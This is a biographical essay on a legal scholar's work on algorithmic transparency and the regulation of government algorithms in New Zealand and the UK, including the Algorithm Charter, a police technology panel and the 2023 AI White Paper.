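*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), which Gavaghan co-wrote with Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, argued that critics were holding machines to an unrealistically high standard. A bank employee who refuses a loan can give reasons but cannot describe the mental processes behind the decision, and may have been influenced by the applicant's clothes more than either of them realises. People often invent reasons afterwards without knowing it. Nobody expects judges to explain a sentence by describing what happened in their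 brains. On this view, an algorithm should give the sort of explanation we accept from people, such as which factors counted and how much. One way to do this is to train a simpler model to imitate the algorithm, then use the simpler model to explain individual decisions.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises and rejects it. The premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill's summary makes the conclusion sound more sweeping than it needs to be, since Zerilli and colleagues agreed that transparency is important and mainly objected to demands for unrealistic levels of it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard directly and describe two kinds of situation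 in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people.

There is good practical reason to expect more from an algorithm than from an official, because an official's hidden prejudice affects the cases that reach one desk, while a flaw in an algorithm can affect everyone an agency deals with. Also, if human explanations are often rationalisations, an algorithm that gives the same kind of explanation is a weak safeguard.

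In their report, Gavaghan and his co-authors asked for the algorithms themselves to be open to public inspection, as well as for explanations that ordinary people could understand. The case of Eric Loomis shows why public inspection matters. He challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the court had considered a COMPAS score, and Northpointe treated its scoring method as a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could still dispute the score itself. New Zealand had mostly avoided this problem by building its tools in-house or buying them from local firms willing to disclose how the tools worked, and the team wanted that to continue.

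### The case for a regulator

New Zealand law already prohibited discrimination and gave people some control over their personal information. The team objected to relying on these rights mainly because individuals have to enforce them. Gavaghan told the University of Otago that people "on the sharp end" of these decisions often have little economic or political power. They may also have no way of knowing whether an algorithm treats some groups differently.

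The team therefore proposed an independent regulator. Before adopting a new predictive algorithm, or using an old one for a new purpose, an agency would assess the proposal itself, as the Ministry of Social Development had begun to do with a detailed questionnaire on privacy, human rights and ethics. The agency would then send the regulator a report that included an accuracy rating. The regulator could accept the proposal, ask for more information, impose conditions or, in rare cases, refuse permission. It would also keep a public register of the government's algorithms and publish an annual report. Agencies would have to keep assessing their algorithms while using them.

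Some of this resembles the rules on hazardous substances that Gavaghan had studied with Moore for their review of nanomaterials. In both cases, most of the scrutiny goes to whatever poses a significant new risk, and somebody has to decide what counts as new. The 2011 review had offered options without recommending any, but this time the authors favoured a fairly "hard-edged" regulator with the power to say no. They were still more tentative than the university's press release suggested. They formally recommended that the government "should consider" a regulator, and they offered no detailed proposal for its form.

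The Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence* collected reactions from three outside experts. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, welcomed the report and hoped it would improve public understanding of algorithms. Benjamin Liu, who teaches commercial law at the University of Auckland, emphasised the benefits of AI and said police in New Delhi had used facial recognition to find 3,000 missing children in four days.

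David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, was more critical. He thought the report understated the risks and that inspecting an algorithm cannot show whether it works. He wanted a regulator, like those for medicines, that would require independent evidence that an algorithm works, monitor its results and stop its use if necessary. The team had considered the medicines model and shared his interest in monitoring, but their scheme had the agency that wanted the algorithm supply its accuracy rating. Parry's version seems safer for decisions about prison or child protection, though it would be slow and expensive for minor ones.

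### What the government did

In July 2020 the government launched the voluntary Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand. Agencies that sign it promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, manage bias in their data and have their algorithms peer reviewed. The charter covers much of what the team had asked for, but it has no independent regulator to enforce it.

The charter also commits agencies to human oversight. They must give people a way to challenge decisions and explain what role humans play in them, which is more substantial than requiring somebody to sign off each decision. That may make the oversight less of a placebo, but it still depends on people knowing that they have something to challenge.

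In 2025 the government added a Public Service AI Framework, which is guidance for agencies, and a national AI strategy that relies mainly on existing laws instead of a dedicated AI act. Neither created the regulator the team had proposed.

### Jobs and a book for the public

The second half of the AI and Law Project was about employment. Gavaghan had asked in 2017 whether replacing a human lawyer with an AI one is more like making the lawyer redundant or swapping one lawyer for another. He had also wondered whether an AI worker could take on the ethical and pastoral duties of lawyers, doctors and teachers. By 2019 the team thought changes to how people work might matter as much as the number of jobs lost.

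*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs and Work in New Zealand* (May 2021), which Gavaghan co-wrote, questions forecasts of how many workers AI would displace.

The five people who wrote the 2019 report also wrote *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* with John Danaher and Merel Noorman. Zerilli was the lead author, and MIT Press published the book in 2021. It introduces general readers to many of the report's subjects, including bias, transparency, control, privacy and employment. Gavaghan had wanted the Centre's debates to reach a similar audience.

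## Advising government in New Zealand, then Bristol

According to the University of Bristol, Gavaghan also advised the New Zealand government directly at the 2018 ministerial summit of the D5, a group of governments that work together on digital services. He then took longer appointments on the Digital Council for Aotearoa (the Māori name for the country) New Zealand in 2020 and on a police panel on new technology in 2021. Both bodies could only advise ministers and police.

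### The Digital Council

The Council had seven members and advised ministers on how the country could benefit most from digital technology. It could commission research and recommend changes but could not make an agency adopt them.

Its project for 2020 was about trust in automated decisions, meaning decisions in which an algorithm does at least part of the work. Gavaghan and another member, Marianne Elliott, led the research for the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand's *Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* (2020). Two other researchers wrote the text, as they explain in New Public's *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?*

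The Council thought earlier research had rarely involved the people these decisions affect most, so it looked for participants among blind people, young people who had been in state care, women from migrant and refugee backgrounds, and Māori and Pacific youth, as well as the general public. In September and October 2020, a design team from Massey University ran workshops with 186 people in three cities and online.

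Each group discussed fictional stories based on real algorithms. The six stories covered streaming services, job applications, support for school leavers, visas, hospital waiting lists and parole. The parole story used RoC*RoI, the reoffending score that Gavaghan's Otago team had examined in 2019. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the algorithm and how much benefit they saw in it. At the in-person workshops, they did this by standing on a large printed board. They then discussed what would make them more comfortable.

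Most participants were fairly comfortable with algorithms doing simple, low-risk tasks quickly, and much less comfortable with them making complex decisions that could change someone's life. But one Pacific youth leader would trust an algorithm with up-to-date data over a doctor, because doctors get tired and emotional. Some participants warned, as the Otago team had, against comparing algorithms with perfect human decision-makers.

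Much of the discomfort had little to do with software. People disliked even an algorithm that worked as designed if the help that followed was useless, and many had very little trust in the agencies. They also complained that agencies collect data about people's problems and lose interest when things go well. One participant, whose job was to help families deal with public services, had asked a benefits office how some families were doing after they no longer needed a benefit, but the office had no data on them. In the parole discussion, somebody pointed out that reoffending data only shows who gets caught and convicted.

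Workshop participants wanted a person involved in any decision that needed judgement or empathy. This seems to conflict with the Otago team's warning that a human in the loop may just agree with the machine, but both can be right, since a reviewer who misses mistakes may still reassure people. The Council recognised the general danger. It distinguished systems that people trust from systems that deserve trust, and noted that clever marketing can make people trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

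The Council made seven recommendations. It wanted the government to:

- pay community groups to run their own data projects
- fund a team to test good practice in the public sector
- set up a public sector hub for automated decision-making
- work with companies on rules for the private sector
- build systems from Māori perspectives
- develop a more diverse digital workforce
- improve the digital skills of public sector leaders

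The hub is the closest thing on this list to the independent regulator that Gavaghan and his co-authors had proposed a year earlier. It is a little surprising that nothing on the list comes closer, because participants had asked for clear rules and someone to enforce them. The Council itself observed that nobody was monitoring whether agencies kept to the government's Algorithm Charter. It had tested its ideas on senior officials, which may have favoured proposals that officials could start on immediately.

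The research is better evidence of what worries people than of how common each worry is. The Council acknowledged that its sample was not representative, partly because of Covid-19 restrictions, and it held no workshops specifically for people in Auckland or rural areas. The Council promised to help put its recommendations into practice, but it did not last, and *Towards trusted and trustworthy automated decision making in Aotearoa* (Brown and Pendergrast, 2024) already described it in the past tense.

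### The police panel

In March 2021 the police announced a six-member Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies with Gavaghan as its first chair. In New Zealand Police's *Next steps in Police’s commitment to the safe and responsible use* (2021), he said that new technologies could make policing more accurate and efficient, but that police had to think through privacy, fairness and human rights before using them. The panel met about four times a year. According to New Zealand Police's *Q&A*, it had no members from industry because the police thought including them could create a conflict of interest.

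New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on technology confirms terms of reference* (2021) summarises the panel's remit, which covered new technologies and algorithms that the police referred to it. Under New Zealand Police's *New technology framework*, several internal police groups can refer a proposal to the panel, and senior police decide whether to go ahead. The panel cannot veto a proposal. It advises in confidence, and the police have promised to publish its advice where possible.

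In 2021, police admitted that they had used three tools for searching social media since 2018, but refused to give details of them. In *Police tight lipped on tools used to scan social media activity*, a report by the public broadcaster RNZ, Gavaghan said that the panel was looking at a proposed trial of a different tool. Of the three already in use, he could say only that it was "possible that we will be asked to look at them in future". The regulator he had proposed in 2019 could have examined them without being asked.

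The panel's first job was to review the consultancy Taylor Fry's stocktake of police algorithms. One algorithm, still in development, would have estimated how likely a driver was to get into serious trouble on the road in the next three years. Officers would have used the estimate at roadside stops to help decide how to deal with the driver.

Gavaghan said in RNZ's *Police drop technology designed to predict motorists* (2021) that the panel was "very concerned" about the technology. He thought it could carry the biases of past policing into future decisions, the same problem his team had described with PredPol.

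Police announced in July 2021 that they had dropped the algorithm. This was a success for the panel, though probably an easy one, since no officer was relying on the tool yet. New Zealand Police's *Technology list and panel advice show Police technology policies are working* (2021) also mentions concerns from Taylor Fry, so the panel shares the credit.

Tools already in use were harder to deal with. Since 2017 an algorithm had helped police compile daily lists of the five highest-risk offenders, nationally and in each district, and nobody had properly updated it. Gavaghan told RNZ that this was not good enough. He also questioned the consultants' low risk rating for a tool that estimates whether a common crime is solvable, since it might influence whether police investigate the crime. The panel's main criticism was that the stocktake contained almost nothing about how these algorithms affect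 Māori. Police accepted all the panel's advice, but the driver algorithm was the only one they said they had abandoned.

The panel's second piece of advice was about the process for approving new technology. Police had drafted a set of principles, the first of which was necessity. The panel noticed that the draft combined two claims, that police need to be able to do something and that they cannot do it without the technology. Either claim seemed to be enough to show necessity, so police could have justified a new tool for a trivial purpose because nothing else would serve it. The Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies' *EPET 21.2 New Technology Framework and Updated Policy* recommended requiring both.

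Police wanted technology to be "explainable", and the panel also asked whether the explanation had to make sense to the officer using the tool, a court, or a member of the public challenging the result. It thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to identify every bias before a tool was trialled, because some biases appear only in use. It warned against importing tools that nobody had tested on New Zealanders. Its greatest concern was that police had promised partnership with Māori but described something closer to taking Māori views into account, with no mention of designing anything together.

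The panel also felt the draft was more about how to use a new technology than whether to use it. It suggested an early point for dropping proposals if the technology should not be used at all.

New Zealand Police made some of the changes. In their reply, *Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies*, they said they had clarified the necessity principle and added co-design with Māori. They were less thorough about a loophole the panel had found. An officer proposing a new tool could decide that the policy did not apply to it, and the panel wanted somebody to record the reasons. Under the current framework, the officer fills in an assessment form and reports the decision, but no further steps are required.

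A consulting firm reviewed the panel in May 2023 and found it was working as intended. The panel's advice had led police to refine some proposals and stop developing others, according to New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies*. The reviewers thought it was too early to judge the panel's overall effect because few of the technologies had gone from development to use. They also wanted the panel to have more expertise on Māori perspectives and the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown.

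Michael Macaulay, a professor of public administration, took over as chair during the review. The police website still includes Gavaghan in its biographies of the panel, but its question-and-answer page doesn't mention him. The panel has outlasted the Digital Council. According to a list of documents from New Zealand Police, it has since advised on generative AI and, in 2026, on AI agents, automated transcription and a trial of number-plate recognition on officers' phones.

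### Bristol and the AI White Paper

Gavaghan took up a post at Bristol in 2023, in both the Law School and the Bristol Digital Futures Institute, where engineers and social scientists work with companies, public bodies and community groups on new digital technology. The UK was deciding how to regulate AI when he arrived.

The government published its AI White Paper in March 2023. It did not want a new AI regulator, which it thought would cause confusion and get in the way of the existing ones. Instead, regulators such as Ofcom, which covers communications, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers data protection, would apply five principles in their own fields:

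- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

A "central function" would coordinate the regulators and look for gaps between them.

There is a reasonable case for this model. AI has so many uses that a single set of detailed rules would fit some of them badly, and a medicines regulator knows more about medicine than a new AI office would. Companies had also told the government that conflicting demands from different regulators could drive small firms out of the market.

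Gavaghan and four Bristol colleagues disagreed in a 19-page submission, *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (2023). The five also wrote a shorter public version, *What are the main shortcomings of the 'pro-innovation approach to AI regulation'* (Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues). They did not say who contributed which argument, so the views that follow cannot be attributed to Gavaghan alone.

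Their broadest complaint was that the government put innovation ahead of the public. They thought it valued public trust mainly as a way to get more people using AI. They also accused it of deregulating and calling it flexibility. The government had promised to remove barriers to innovation quickly, but it had not explained why any existing safeguard was no longer needed, even though it acknowledged that AI was creating new risks.

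The government could reply that economic growth is also in the public interest, but the practical objections are harder to answer. The plan depended on existing regulators, but the government had not worked out what each of them covered or had the power to do, so nobody could tell how much AI would be left without a regulator. Charlesworth and colleagues singled out policing, where they found the rules on buying and using AI fragmented and unclear. The government was also changing some of the laws that the plan relied on.

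The government had given the central function important jobs but had not explained where it would sit, who would fund it or who would hold it to account. Ministers would also have a large say in the system and would judge its success partly by how much innovation it produced. The five thought this could undermine regulators' independence.

They called the principles "undeliverable", because the government had not explained what they meant or given regulators the legal power to enforce them. To apply the fairness principle, for example, a regulator would first have to choose between competing definitions like those in the COMPAS dispute. Regulators could easily choose differently, leaving the UK with the patchwork of rules that the White Paper was supposed to replace. Many regulators also lacked technical staff, and the five worried that reliance on AI could erode the skills regulators did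 have.

In New Zealand, Gavaghan had argued for a new regulator. The public version of the Bristol response instead calls for a more nuanced approach that builds on the independence of existing regulators. The two positions are compatible because the New Zealand proposal covered only government algorithms, while the White Paper covered the whole economy.

The UK Government responded to its consultation in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). It kept the model but filled in some gaps. It had begun to set up the central function, with a team to assess risks across sectors, and planned a steering committee that would include regulators. It published guidance on the principles and offered £10 million to improve regulators' expertise. It also said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported its approach, though their support is unlikely to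 have reassured anyone who thought the plan favoured industry.

This partly answered the complaints about the central function and technical skills, though £10 million is not much to share among so many regulators. The government also asked several regulators to explain their approach to AI by the end of April 2024. Those explanations would help with the missing map, but the Bristol authors had argued that the government needed one before choosing the model.

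The government said that every country would eventually need some mandatory rules, but that legislating before it understood the risks could do more harm than good. It still made a case for future binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose systems.

### UK legislation in 2026

The UK Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by 2026 it had dropped the plan. As of June 2026 the UK had no general AI act and the government was not proposing one. Several members of the House of Lords objected to this in a debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

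The minister, Baroness Lloyd, defended a position very close to the White Paper's. She said that most AI should be regulated where people use it, because it has many uses and existing regulators understand their own sectors. In January 2026 the government had written to 19 regulators asking how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who wants a general AI bill, asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator. The Bristol authors had warned about the same gaps three years earlier.

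The main new proposal is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions known as sandboxes. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that a successful test could lead the government to disapply a law permanently. If he is right, the Bristol authors' charge of deregulation will look stronger than it did in 2023.

There may be more progress on data protection. The Information Commissioner's Office plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm TLT (2026). The code could make some of the principles more definite, at least where AI uses personal data.

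### Existential risk

Charlesworth and colleagues began the public version of their response, a blog post, by complaining that AI regulation had reached the headlines only recently, "on the back of questionable claims about existential AI threats". They did not say which claims they meant or what was wrong with them. Because the post was jointly written, it is weak evidence of Gavaghan's own view, and he does not seem to have published a fuller one since.

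The remark has not held up especially well. By February 2024 the government was listing AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, among the most pressing future risks. In the 2026 Lords debate, Lord Watson said humans would lose control once AI developed further AI. Lord Rees, the astronomer, thought talk of human extinction might be exaggerated and worried more about the collapse of connected networks such as electricity grids.

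Still, people can doubt predictions of extinction and want strict regulation, and the Bristol authors clearly wanted stricter regulation. The harms in their response are mostly ones Gavaghan had studied for years, such as unfair official decisions and weak protection of people's rights. Rules against those harms might not do much about a system that its own developers could not control.

### Recent chapters

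Gavaghan's other recent publications are mostly chapters in academic collections. He has written about regulating AI in healthcare, a subject that combines his two main fields, for *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*. Gavaghan and Jess (2025) returned to the subject of the Otago project's second report in *Regulating AI and employment rights*, written for a book about workers' privacy.

The most unusual is *A phased approach to protection of artificial beings*, a chapter in the collection *Novel Beings*. As the title suggests, it is about introducing legal protection for such beings in stages. The standard Gavaghan had used for embryos was whether they had ever been conscious. This would be much harder to apply to a machine, because there is no agreed test for machine consciousness. Protection in stages might be one way to act before anyone finds such a test.
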